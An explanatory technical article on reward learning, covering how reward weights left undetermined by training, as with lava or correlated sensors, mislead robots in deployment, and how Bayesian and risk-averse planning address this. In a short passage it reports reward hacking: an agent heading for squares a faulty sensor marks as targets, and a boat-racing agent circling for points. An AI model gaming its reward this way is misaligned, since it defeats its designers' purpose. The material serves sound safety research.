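# When reward features that were constant or correlated in training come apart in deployment

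## How agents learn reward weights, and how a robot comes to drive over lava

Reward learning is the study, in machine learning and robotics, of how an artificial agent can work out what people want it to do. The agent may be a robot arm, a car, or a program that moves a marker around a map. A reward function represents what people want by giving a number to anything the agent might do, with higher numbers for better behaviour. An engineer can write this function by hand, or the agent can infer it from watching a person do the task. Either way, the function is based on particular surroundings, and the agent then uses it in different ones.

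Reusing a reward function in new surroundings causes trouble when something varies there that never varied in training. If no training map had lava on it, training gave no evidence of how bad lava is, yet the reward function will still assign some number to driving across it. Likewise, if two quantities always rose and fell together in training, there was no way to tell which of them people cared about. The agent's behavior can then depend on reward weights that training did not determine.

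### A map with dirt, grass and a target

In one example, a robot moves around a map two squares high and six wide, one square at a time, up, down, left or right. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach a target in the bottom right. The top row is all dirt. The bottom row has one square of dirt and then three of grass between the start and the target.

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. On this map, it is the square the robot stands on. A *trajectory*, written ξ (Greek xi), is the sequence of states from start to finish. A *feature* is a measured property on which the reward may depend. This example starts with three features, which record whether a square is dirt, grass or the target, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. A trajectory's *feature counts*, φ(ξ), are the sums of these values over its steps. Not counting the starting square, the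 straight route along the bottom has counts of 1 dirt, 3 grass and 1 target, and the detour along the top has 6 dirt, 0 grass and 1 target.

A *linear reward* multiplies each count by a number, its *reward weight*, and adds the results:

w·φ(ξ) = w_dirt × (dirt squares) + w_grass × (grass squares) + w_target × (target reached)

Suppose each dirt square has weight −1 and the target has weight +10. The weight on grass then settles which route is better.

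| Route | Dirt | Grass | Target | Reward if grass weighs −3 | Reward if grass weighs −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Detour | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

A robot that plans well takes the detour in the first case and cuts across the lawn in the second because one reward weight differs. The map and the robot's driving skill are the same in both cases.

Real applications use the same arithmetic with more features. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) described a taxi route by 22 counts, including the miles driven on each class of road and the number of hard left turns. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) still used a linear reward, for a simulated robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. Its features, such as the distance to a laptop, the distance to a person and how upright the cup stays, are summed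 along the arm's path.

### Learning the weights from demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. If the robot only copies an expert's turns, it has no guidance at an intersection the expert never visited, but if it has learned that the expert favours high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan a route through unfamiliar streets. The main attraction of a learned reward is that it carries over to new places, but its mistakes carry over too.

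People do not always take the best route, so the inference needs some model of how they choose. The usual one makes better trajectories exponentially more likely:

P(ξ|w) ∝ exp(β w·φ(ξ))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the actual probability is this expression divided by its sum over all the trajectories the person could have taken. β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks good trajectories. At β = 0 every trajectory is equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best. If grass is again worth −3 on the map, and the straight route and the detour are the only options, the detour is 4 points better, so the model gives it a 98% chance at β = 1 and a 73% chance at β = 0.25.

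Ziebart and colleagues derived the exponential rule by looking for a distribution over paths that matches the demonstrator's average feature counts without adding any other assumptions. (Their formula has no β, since scaling up all the weights has the same effect.) *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) instead derives the rule for a person who is satisfied with a reward that is, on average, within some margin of the best available. A wider margin means a lower β. Neither argument shows that people really choose this way, and the formula as written also assumes that the outcome of each action is certain. When outcomes depend on chance, the probability of a trajectory has to include the probability of each chance event along it.

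The learner fits the weights by comparing two sets of feature counts. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the direction in which to adjust the weights as the demonstrator's counts minus the counts the current weights predict. Suppose the learner's current weight on grass is −1, with β = 1. It then expects the person to take the straight route 88% of the time, and so to cross about 2.6 grass squares per trip. The person takes the detour and crosses none. The difference is negative, so the learner lowers the weight on grass.

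The method does well on data similar to its training data. Ziebart and colleagues collected location data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving, and fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips. On the rest, the route their model rated most likely shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. Both groups of trips came from the same drivers in the same city, so the comparison did not test how the model would perform on a new kind of road.

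### Prior and posterior

Even on the tiny map, a single demonstration does not determine the weight on grass, because any value sufficiently below −1 explains the detour. Ziebart and colleagues called recovering the exact weights an ill-posed problem, and noted that if every weight is zero, any behaviour is optimal.

One response is to keep the whole range of possibilities and attach a probability to each. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed treating an expert's actions as evidence in the ordinary statistical sense. The learner begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution over reward weights that expresses what is plausible before any evidence comes in. The evidence then turns the prior into a *posterior*:

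P(w|ξ) ∝ P(ξ|w) × P(w)

Suppose the weight on grass is either −3 or −1, each with a prior probability of 50%, and a person takes the detour. With β = 1, the probability of that choice is 98% if the weight is −3 and 12% if it is −1, so the posterior probability of −3 is 89%. A second detour raises it to between 98% and 99%. If the learner assumes the person is less reliable, with β = 0.25, the first detour raises the probability of −3 to only 66%.

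Someone has to choose the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggested a uniform prior when nothing is known about the rewards in advance, one concentrated around zero when most states probably don't matter, and one with peaks at both ends of the scale for planning problems in which a few goal states have high rewards. The choice makes little difference to a weight when there is plenty of evidence about it, but without any evidence, the learner's estimate of that weight depends entirely on the prior.

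In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) observe that large applications of inverse reinforcement learning, such as those in Google Maps and on vehicles in heavy city traffic, generally keep one best estimate of the reward and discard the alternatives. Earlier methods for getting a full posterior over rewards needed so much computation that they mostly worked only in small problems. The method Bajgar and colleagues propose can be trained on raw images from two Atari games, a first for the Bayesian approach.

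### Learning from a reward that somebody wrote

Often a designer writes the reward function without using demonstrations, then tests and adjusts it until the agent behaves as desired. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) calls the result a *proxy reward* and the reward the designer intends the *true reward*. An agent that maximises the proxy exactly as written is a *literal agent*. A proxy can also be learned from data. The standard example in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is a neural network fitted to people's choices between pairs of outcomes, as is common in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots.

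Jeon and colleagues treat demonstrations and written rewards as choices. A person giving a demonstration chooses among all the trajectories they could have shown. A designer chooses among all the reward functions they could have written, each of which is as good as the behaviour it would produce. The exponential rule then applies to both, so a written reward can serve as evidence that updates a prior over the true reward, which is the idea behind inverse reward design. Jeon and colleagues point out that when choices are implicit in this way, nobody observes the full set of options the person had in mind, and a wrong guess about that set can make the inference worse.

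### The lava story

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce the problem with an engineer, Alice, who is building a robot, Rob, to drive to a target. Alice expects Rob to meet grass lawns and dirt paths. She trains a perception system to tell these terrains apart and uses its output to define a reward for reaching the target quickly and avoiding grass where possible. Once deployed, Rob encounters lava, which Alice never considered. The perception system was not trained on lava, so it produces a meaningless classification, which the reward function converts into an arbitrary number. As a result, Rob may drive into the lava and be destroyed. Alice would have penalised lava had she thought of it, but her maps contained none, so the penalty would not have changed Rob's driving on them, and testing there could not have exposed the omission. The paper calls this sort of failure a *negative side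 effect*.

Suppose one dirt square in the middle of the small map's top row becomes lava, and the robot has a fourth feature that counts lava squares. Its weight is zero because nobody had a reason to set it. With grass at −3, the straight route still scores 0. The detour now scores 5, one point more than before, because the lava square adds 0 where the dirt square added −1, so the literal agent drives over the lava. If the lava weight had been −100, the detour would have scored −95 and the robot would have crossed the lawn.

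Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe a version of the example in which nothing is missing from training. The robot has two sensors, each of which reports whether a square is grass, dirt or target. Both are always right on the training map, so a reward that relies on the first sensor produces the same driving as one that relies on the second. In deployment, some squares register as grass on one sensor and as target on the other. If the proxy relies on the sensor that reports a target, the literal agent may head for those squares and collect its reward without reaching a real target. This is *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well on the written reward while defeating its purpose. They compare it to a boat-racing game in which points and winning usually went together, until an agent found that it could collect points by circling in place without ever winning the race.

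### Wrong weight, missing feature, bad driving

Seeing a robot in a lava pit doesn't reveal why it drove in, and different causes need different remedies. In the small map, the robot has the right feature, a lava counter, but gives it the wrong weight. Some setting of the weights would have kept the robot out, so more evidence or more caution about that weight could help.

If the robot has no feature that separates lava from other terrain, there may be no such setting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by the red, green and blue values of its colour: a weighted sum of three colour values is unlikely to come close to the true reward, whatever the weights. Uncertainty over the weights is then uncertainty among wrong answers. (Alice's story as told is closer to this case than to the first, since her perception system has no category for lava. The simplest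 experiments in the same paper supply a lava indicator, which makes it a problem about a weight.)

A missing feature can also corrupt the weights on the features that are present. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had twelve people guide a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, keeping the cup away from their own bodies. The robot had a feature for distance to the laptop on the table but none for distance to the person. From one starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop, and from one such path the robot inferred, with high confidence, that the person wanted to keep the cup away from the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop, and from one of their paths the robot correctly inferred that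 none of its hypotheses fitted well.

The robot could detect the poor fit because Bobu and colleagues had it estimate β along with the weights, and β comes out low when no weights can explain the behaviour. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), when β falls below a threshold, the robot stops adjusting its weights and asks the person to teach it a new feature. The laptop case shows that this check can fail, because a correlated feature can make a wrong explanation fit.

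A robot can also drive over lava when its reward is correct. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes how a policy (a rule for choosing actions) trained to copy an expert makes small errors, drifts into situations the expert never demonstrated, and does worse the further it drifts. Such a robot might end up in lava even if its reward function penalizes lava properly, or if it has no reward function. If it has one, a simple check is to use it to score the path the robot took. If a safe route was available and would have scored higher, the fault is in the planning or steering. If the lava route scored highest, the fault is in the reward.

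Linear rewards are the natural choice for studying that last kind of fault because one can compute everything in them. Most real rewards are surely not linear in any short list of features, and a neural network trained on images doesn't provide a list to inspect. On the small map, however, the detour beats the straight route exactly when 5 w_dirt exceeds 3 w_grass, so if the weight on dirt is −1, the weight on grass must be below about −1.67. Every comparison between two trajectories gives an inequality like this, and a feature with the same count on both drops out.

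## Theory: which weights the training evidence leaves undetermined

Equal counts drop out of the exponential choice model just as they drop out of a comparison between two routes. Dividing the top and bottom of its formula by exp(β w·φ(ξ)) gives

P(ξ|w) = 1 / Σ exp(β w·(φ(ξ′) − φ(ξ)))

The sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ the person could have taken, including ξ itself. The weights now multiply only differences in feature counts between available trajectories.

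Let d be a change to the weights, with one number for each feature, and suppose that d·(φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)) = 0 for every pair of available trajectories. Adding d to w, or any multiple td of it, then leaves every term in the sum as it was. Each possible demonstration is exactly as probable under w + td as under w, which makes d an *undetermined direction*. The likelihood cancels out of Bayes' rule:

P(w + td | data) / P(w | data) = P(w + td) / P(w)

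Suppose a learner starts out thinking a lava weight of −100 half as likely as a lava weight of 0, whatever the other weights are. It will still think so after a million demonstrations on maps without lava. (A prior can also tie weights together, for instance by assuming that people who dislike grass dislike lava too. Demonstrations about grass would then shift the learner's belief about lava, but only because of that assumption.)

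The same goes for a reward written by a designer, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues score each possible proxy by the true reward its behaviour earns on the training map. Moving the true weights along d adds the same amount to the score of every proxy the designer could have written, so the change cancels, as does a constant added to every trajectory's counts. A zero weight on lava in Alice's proxy is therefore no evidence that she thinks lava is harmless.

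### Constant and correlated features

For a constant feature, d has a 1 in that feature's place and 0 everywhere else. Lava is constant on lava-free maps, with a count of 0 on every trajectory, and the target is constant on the small map, with a count of 1, because every route ends there. Changing the target's weight from +10 to −10 or 1,000 would not change the robot's route on that map.

Suppose two features i and j satisfy φ_j = cφ_i on every available trajectory. The undetermined direction is (c, −1), because adding tc to w_i and subtracting t from w_j changes the reward by tcφ_i − tφ_j = 0. In the two-sensor example, c is 1, so weights of −3 and 0 on the first and second sensors' grass readings produce the same driving in training as weights of 0 and −3, or 10 and −13.

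An undetermined direction can also involve features that don't match. If the straight route and the detour are the only options on the small map, the straight route has 5 fewer dirt squares and 3 more grass squares. Raising or lowering the dirt weight by 3 and the grass weight by 5 together then leaves the difference in reward between the routes unchanged. For example, weights of −1 for dirt and −3 for grass make the detour 4 points better, and so do −4 and −8.

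The ambiguity goes away if the robot can also take a third route, which crosses one square of grass and then moves up to the dirt row, for a total of 5 dirt squares and 1 grass square. This route is 2 points worse than the detour under the weights −1 and −3, and 4 points worse under −4 and −8, so how often a person takes it is evidence about which pair is right. In general, the data can determine as many independent combinations of weights as there are independent differences in feature counts among the available trajectories.

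### Features that almost match

Features in real data are more often nearly correlated than perfectly so. The data then contain some information about the difference between their weights, and the choice model gives its amount. The log-probability of a demonstration is

log P(ξ|w) = β w·φ(ξ) − log Σ exp(β w·φ(ξ′))

Statisticians measure the information in a demonstration by how sharply its log-likelihood curves as the weights change. The first term is linear in w, so it has no curvature. The curvature of the second is β² times the covariance matrix of the feature counts, which measures how much the features vary, separately and together, across trajectories weighted by their probability under the model. Along a unit vector u, the information from one demonstration is therefore β² times the variance of u·φ. This is zero exactly when u·φ is the same on every available trajectory, which is the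 condition for an undetermined direction.

Take two features, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.99 between them. Their sum varies a great deal from one trajectory to the next and their difference hardly at all: the variance is 1.99 along the shared direction (1, 1) and 0.01 along the difference (1, −1), with both scaled to length 1. Let the prior variance of each weight be 1, let β = 1, and give the learner 20 demonstrations. Information adds up, so the posterior variance along a direction is

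1 / (1/prior variance + demonstrations × β² × variance of the counts)

which is 1/(1 + 20 × 0.01) = 0.83 along the difference.

| | Shared direction (1, 1) | Difference (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of feature counts in training | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| Posterior variance after 20 demonstrations | 0.0245 | 0.83 |
| Uncertainty about the return when deployment offers a choice with this Δφ (standard deviation) | 0.22 | 1.29 |
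| Demonstrations needed for a posterior variance of 0.1 | 5 | 900 |

Δφ is the difference in feature counts between two options the agent has in deployment. Before any demonstrations, the standard deviation was 1.41 both for a choice that raises the two features together and for a choice that trades one for the other. Twenty demonstrations removed most of the uncertainty about the first choice and almost none about the second.

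Collecting more of the same data is an inefficient way to fix this. If the correlation in training were lowered to 0.9, 90 demonstrations would be enough instead of 900, and with uncorrelated features, 9 would be enough.

These figures come from a local Gaussian approximation, which treats the curvature as fixed near the best-fitting weights, although it changes with the weights. On the small map with two routes and β = 1, the variance of the grass count is 0.94 when the grass weight is −1 but only 0.16 when it is −3, because the person then almost always takes the detour. Despite the factor of β², raising β can also reduce the information in a demonstration. With a grass weight of −3, a demonstration carries 0.11 units of information about that weight at β = 0.25, 0.16 at β = 1, and almost none at β = 4, where the person takes the better route nearly every time and so reveals little about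 how much better it is.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with high probability, the true weights lie inside an ellipsoid around the estimate that is wider in directions where the learner has less information. The guarantee holds only once the learner has some minimum of information about every direction that its environments can determine, because before that the estimate may be too far from the true weights for the curvature there to be informative. The paper also distinguishes information from variability in feature counts. When outcomes depend partly on chance, some of that variability reveals nothing about preferences, so the plain covariance overstates how much a demonstration reveals about them.

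### When a wrong weight costs something

Let δ be the learned weights minus the true ones. When the agent compares two trajectories whose features differ by Δφ, its estimate of the difference in reward is off by δ·Δφ. If this error is zero for every choice the agent faces, the agent ranks its options correctly by their true reward, however large δ is.

In the lava example, the robot's weight on lava is too high by 100. The error has no effect on a map without lava, but when one square of the detour turns to lava, the robot overestimates the detour's reward by 100 points.

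A nonzero δ·Δφ can still be harmless. The agent picks the worse of two options only if the error outweighs the true gap in value between them. It then loses that gap, which is 95 points in the example because the lawn is worth 0 and the lava route −95. The loss on each choice therefore can't exceed the error, so small errors cause small losses. But the data don't limit the size of the error along an undetermined direction.

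Researchers normally test a learned reward on demonstrations held out from training, but this can't detect an error along an undetermined direction if those demonstrations come from the same setting, as the Pittsburgh taxi trips did. Two weight vectors that differ only along that direction assign every held-out demonstration the same probability, so they get the same score. When features are nearly perfectly correlated, the test can detect such an error only weakly. In the two-feature example, an error of length 1 along the difference direction makes a typical held-out demonstration about half a percent less probable, but shifts the agent's estimate by 1.41 points in a deployment choice with Δφ = (1, −1).

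Villin and colleagues relate the loss in a new environment to how much a demonstration there would have taught the learner. Their bound on the loss has two factors: the squared error of the estimated weights, weighted by the information collected so far, and the most information the new environment would add in any direction, relative to what the learner already has. Both the loss and the information depend on how strongly behaviour in that environment responds to the weights. For example, a robot can learn about lava from demonstrations in environments that contain it, which are also the environments where not knowing about lava would get the robot destroyed.

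### Avoided features and absent features

Suppose a person demonstrates the small map 20 times and takes the detour every time. The grass count is 0 in all 20 demonstrations because the person avoided the grass, which is evidence about their preferences. The lava count is also 0, but only because the map has no lava, so it isn't evidence of whether they would avoid it.

The person could have crossed the grass, so the choice model's sum includes the straight route, and the grass weight affects the probability of a detour. With dirt at −1 and β = 1, 20 detours in a row have a probability of 70% if the grass weight is −3, but about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ if it is −1. No available route crosses lava, so every lava weight from −1,000 to 1,000 fits equally well. To tell the two cases apart, the learner has to know which routes were available as well as which one the person took. Lava behind a wall that no route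 can pass counts as absent even if it is in plain view. If the person never noticed the way across the lawn, a learner that assumes they did will wrongly infer that they dislike crossing grass.

Even when the demonstrations avoid a feature, much about its weight can remain undetermined. The 20 detours rule out grass weights much above −1.67, but a weight of −10 explains them slightly better than −3, and −100 does about as well as −10. Suppose the robot moves to a map where the detour has 16 dirt squares and the straight route is unchanged. Crossing the lawn is now right if the grass weight is above −5 and wrong if it is below, and the demonstrations provide little evidence about which is true. The Gaussian approximation is poor here because the evidence bounds the weight on only one side.

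*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as inequalities. As β grows without limit, demonstrations, corrections, emergency stops and choices between two trajectories all reduce to inequalities of the form w·Δφ ≥ 0, where Δφ is the preferred trajectory's feature counts minus the other's. These inequalities bound the weight of an avoided feature, which has a nonzero entry in some Δφ, but not the weight of an absent feature, whose entry is zero in every Δφ.

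They also compare types of feedback. With five queries, demonstrations narrowed the range of possible rewards the most, because each one ranks the chosen behaviour above many alternatives at once. With unlimited queries, comparisons did best, because they can also rank the alternatives that a demonstration rejects against each other. For example, a comparison can show whether three squares of grass are worse than fifteen of dirt, which the 20 detours left open. But both trajectories in a comparison have to be possible in the environment, so comparisons on a map without lava still give no information about lava.

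### More feedback or different surroundings

The undetermined directions depend on the environment because the environment limits which differences in feature counts are available. Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback in a single environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward. Their teaching method therefore first selects environments that add constraints the others lack, then selects questions.

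Villin and colleagues name two sources of undetermined directions. One is a change to the reward in states that nobody can reach, which covers absent features. The other is *potential shaping*, in which extra rewards and penalties cancel out over a whole trajectory. For example, suppose a delivery robot always travels from the same starting address to the same destination, with one feature for metres climbed and another for metres descended. Metres climbed minus metres descended always equals the height difference between the addresses, so adding 1 to the climbing weight and subtracting 1 from the descending weight changes every trip's reward by the same amount. The ambiguity matters once the robot can choose between destinations at different heights.

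Earlier work shows that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. Later work adds a rule for choosing where to request demonstrations. The learner first cycles through all the available environments, then repeatedly requests demonstrations in the one with the largest estimated information gain. This needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with. Across the available environments, the loss after n rounds falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. In any other environment there may be an additional loss that doesn't shrink with n, because the learner can't learn about features, such as lava, that none of the available environments contain.

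An imperfect demonstrator can also help narrow down the reward function, by trying state-action pairs (a situation and what the person does in it) that a good one would skip. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies the *feasible set*, which is all the reward functions consistent with the evidence. It assumes an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour, and keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. A new demonstrator is sure to shrink the set if their limit is below the share of time they spend on new pairs, divided by the number of pairs earlier demonstrators covered. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs and the new one spends 20% of the time on others, a limit below 0.004 guarantees that the set shrinks, on a scale where the rewards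 of all pairs add up to 1.

That condition is demanding, but it is sufficient rather than necessary, so the set may shrink without it. The method also relies on the stated limits being true. If a demonstrator is worse than its stated limit, the true reward can fall outside the set. Some useless rewards also always remain in the set, such as one that gives every state-action pair the same value and so makes every policy optimal.

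### Choosing one reward when many fit

When the available feedback fits several rewards, most algorithms return whichever one their optimiser reaches and treat it as the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the output with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit. They call this minimised worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the task. It depends on the task because the same ambiguity can be serious for one purpose and trivial for another. Suppose two rewards fit the data. One gives action A 1 point and action B 0, and the other gives A 0.99 and B 1. The rewards disagree about which action is best, but an agent that takes A loses at most 0.01.

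For the task of estimating how much better one policy is than another, they prove that the best answer is the midpoint of the range that the fitting rewards allow, with a worst-case error of half the range. They illustrate this with a simulated three-lane road that has a ball, a square and a triangle on it. The learner gets six pieces of feedback from a simulated person and has to estimate how strongly that person prefers always steering right to always steering left. The fitting rewards put the answer anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback didn't even settle which policy the person prefers. The midpoint is 0.2, and can be wrong by at most 0.82. An answer based on an arbitrary fitting reward could have been wrong by 1.64. (The true value was 0.39.)

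When the loss behaves like a distance, this approach can at most halve the worst-case error. Planning losses don't behave like distances, and for them the gain can be much larger. If the feasible set includes a reward under which every behaviour is optimal, an algorithm that picks that reward may then choose terrible behaviour, even when some other behaviour would have been optimal under every reward in the set.

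The safest reward to plan with may not fit the data. For example, two rewards might both fit, one giving three actions 1, 0 and 0.5 points and the other giving them 0, 1 and 0.5. The third action scores half a point less than the best action under either reward, while each of the others could score a full point less. Neither reward makes the third action best, and no average of the two makes it the only best action, so choosing it means planning with a reward from outside the feasible set.

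All of this assumes that rewards have a limited size. In the road example's framework, they lie between 0 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe a case where, without a limit, every policy has an infinite worst-case loss, so the rule gives no reason to prefer any of them. For an undetermined weight, such as the one on lava, the chosen limit determines the worst case.

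### Averaging over the rewards that fit

A less pessimistic option is to minimise the average loss across the feasible set, weighting each reward by a prior. In the centroid paper, Lazzati and Metelli prove that this is equivalent to planning with a single reward, the weighted average of the feasible ones, because returns are linear in the reward. With reward weights, the average of w·φ(ξ) over the posterior is the average w times φ(ξ), so the spread of the posterior has no effect on the result.

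If the prior on an undetermined weight, such as the one for lava, is symmetric around zero, the weight's average is zero both before and after training. An agent that plans with this average then drives over the lava just as the literal agent does, even though its posterior correctly reflects that training gave no information about lava. To avoid this, the agent needs either a prior that already disfavors lava or a planning rule that takes the spread of the posterior into account.

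Lazzati and Metelli also calculate the average reward under priors they designed. For an expert who always acts optimally, the average is 1 for the action the expert took in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. In a state the expert never visited, each of the A available actions is equally likely to be the best one, so each gets 1/A. This reward therefore carries no special penalty for unfamiliar states. With four directions of movement, any step from an unvisited square earns 0.25, which is more than a step the expert declined to take on a visited one. In small simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, where the new environment reversed the effect of each action, agents that planned with this kind of reward tended to repeat the expert's actions in the squares the expert had visited. The simulations illustrate the method's behaviour but don't measure whether repeating those actions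 achieves what the expert wanted.

Choosing a prior is difficult because even the usual "uninformative" one can favour some behaviours over others, as Lazzati and Metelli show. Ramachandran and Amir proposed this prior, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli's example has two states and two actions, so there are four possible fixed policies. An even-handed prior would make each policy optimal a quarter of the time, but under this one, a policy is optimal for only a sixth of the rewards when the agent cares about the future almost as much as the present.

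The paper's replacement priors give every fixed policy an equal chance in the training environment. They limit the return the best policy can earn there instead of limiting the rewards directly, which ties the priors to that environment. The paper proves that the same prior can favour one policy over another in a different environment. The uniform prior has a modest advantage here because, for optimal experts, its bias disappears on average over randomly drawn environments. But deployment is in one particular environment, where either kind of prior can bias the agent's choice before it has any evidence about the new features.

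## Theory: planning when the weights are uncertain

Two agents with the same posterior can behave differently because they may use different rules for choosing a plan when the reward is uncertain. Suppose a robot can reach its target in 4 steps by crossing one square of lava, or in 8 steps by going around. The robot loses 1 point per step, and the reward for arriving is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice. No training map contained lava, and the robot's posterior gives equal probability to lava weights of −5, 0 and +5.

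| Lava weight | Return of the short path | Return of the long path |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −9 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +5 | +1 | −8 |
| Mean | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −9 | −8 |

Crossing the lava has an average return of −4 and a worst-case return of −9, while going around has a return of −8 on both measures. A robot that maximises its average return therefore crosses the lava, and one that maximises its worst-case return goes around.

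### Planning with the mean

Because returns are linear in the weights, maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the mean weights. The mean lava weight here is 0. It would still be 0 if the possible weights were −1,000, 0 and +1,000, so the robot would cross the lava in that case too.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject this rule because it ignores the uncertainty that inverse reward design is meant to estimate. But there is a good argument for it, which *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) traces to Ramachandran and Amir. If the posterior is right, and losing a point matters as much as gaining one, no other rule does better on average. In the example, the robot loses 4 points on average by going around.

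Caution is justified only if one of those premises is false. The posterior is easy to doubt, since an engineer who considered lava would think it more likely to be bad than good. The other premise fails if the robot can't recover from a mistake. If lava destroys the robot, for example, it can't make up the loss on later trips.

### The worst case and the worst share

The cautious rule that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use takes a set of weight vectors from the posterior and picks the trajectory whose lowest reward across the set is highest:

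ξ* = argmax_ξ min_i wᵢ·φ(ξ)

Under a worst-case criterion, a single very unlikely weight vector can decide the plan. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this inflexible and instead use *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return over a stated worst share of cases. A very small share gives a result close to the worst case, and a share of 100% gives the mean.

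Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, developed a way to optimise CVaR for investment portfolios, and Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, apply it to a posterior over rewards. If X is the uncertain return and q is the share, then

CVaR = max_σ { σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / q }

Here σ (sigma) is a trial threshold, and the expectation is the average amount by which returns fall short of it. For the worst half of cases on the short path, a threshold of σ = −4 leaves only the −9 case falling short, by 5 points with probability 1/3. The average shortfall is 5/3, and the formula gives −4 − (5/3)/(1/2) = −7.33. No other threshold gives a higher value, so the CVaR is −7.33, and a robot that plans for its worst half crosses the lava. For the worst third, the short path's CVaR is −9, so the robot goes around.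 Its choice changes at a share of 5/12, or about 42%.

Averaging every return at or below the threshold works only for continuous distributions, as Brown and colleagues point out, and a posterior made of samples isn't one. For the worst half, it would give −6.5, which is too high because it counts all the −4 cases when only half of them belong. The formula avoids this error and also lets a computer choose the threshold and the plan together, which Brown and colleagues do with a linear program.

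The threshold on its own is called *value at risk*. It doesn't depend on how bad the cases beyond it are. For example, if lava destroys the robot in 4% of cases, the value at risk for the worst 5% is the same whether the robot is worth ten dollars or a million. CVaR for the worst 5% does depend on the robot's value, because it includes those cases.

Brown and colleagues then combine the two criteria by maximising λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR, where λ (lambda) runs from 0 to 1. If CVaR is taken over the worst third, the short path scores −4λ − 9(1 − λ) = 5λ − 9. This is higher than −8 when λ is above 0.2, so a fairly small weight on the mean is enough to send the robot across the lava.

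Papers label the share in opposite ways. Brown and colleagues write α = 0.95 for the worst 5%. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026), which deals with agents that can't observe the full state, uses α = 1 for the ordinary average and lower values for more caution. An α of 0.95 can therefore mean strong caution or almost none.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

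Another rule subtracts some multiple k of the return's standard deviation from its mean. If w̄ is the mean weight vector and C is the covariance matrix of the posterior, a trajectory scores

w̄·φ(ξ) − k √(φ(ξ)ᵀ C φ(ξ))

The short path's return has a standard deviation of 4.08, so the robot goes around if k is above 0.98.

Bajgar and colleagues illustrate the rule on a small grid where the learner knows the reward of every tile but one. That tile lies between the agent and the goal, and the learner's prior for its reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. After one demonstration, the estimated value is 8.0 for crossing the tile and 5.2 for going around it. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the value of crossing to 2.7, so the agent goes around.

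This rule is equivalent to worst-case planning over the weight vectors in an ellipsoid around the mean, those with (w − w̄)ᵀ C⁻¹ (w − w̄) ≤ k². The lowest reward that any of them gives a trajectory is exactly the trajectory's mean reward minus k standard deviations. For a Gaussian posterior, CVaR has the same form, with k = 2.06 for the worst 5% and k = 1.75 for the worst 10%, so the three rules differ only in the value of k.

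In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), Zhu, Jordan and Jiao apply the ellipsoid version to rewards learned from people's choices between two responses, as in chatbot training. They construct a problem with four options in which an agent that acts on the best-fitting weights loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. The pessimistic agent's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. In more recent theory, such as *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), the agent also plans for the worst reward inside a confidence region.

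When the posterior isn't Gaussian, the penalty can lead to a plainly bad choice, because it penalizes variation above the mean as well as below it. Suppose the possible lava weights were 0, +5 and +10. The short path would then return −4, 1 or 6, all better than the −8 from going around, yet a robot with k above 2.2 would still go around. Neither worst-case planning nor CVaR can choose a path that is worse under every possible weight.

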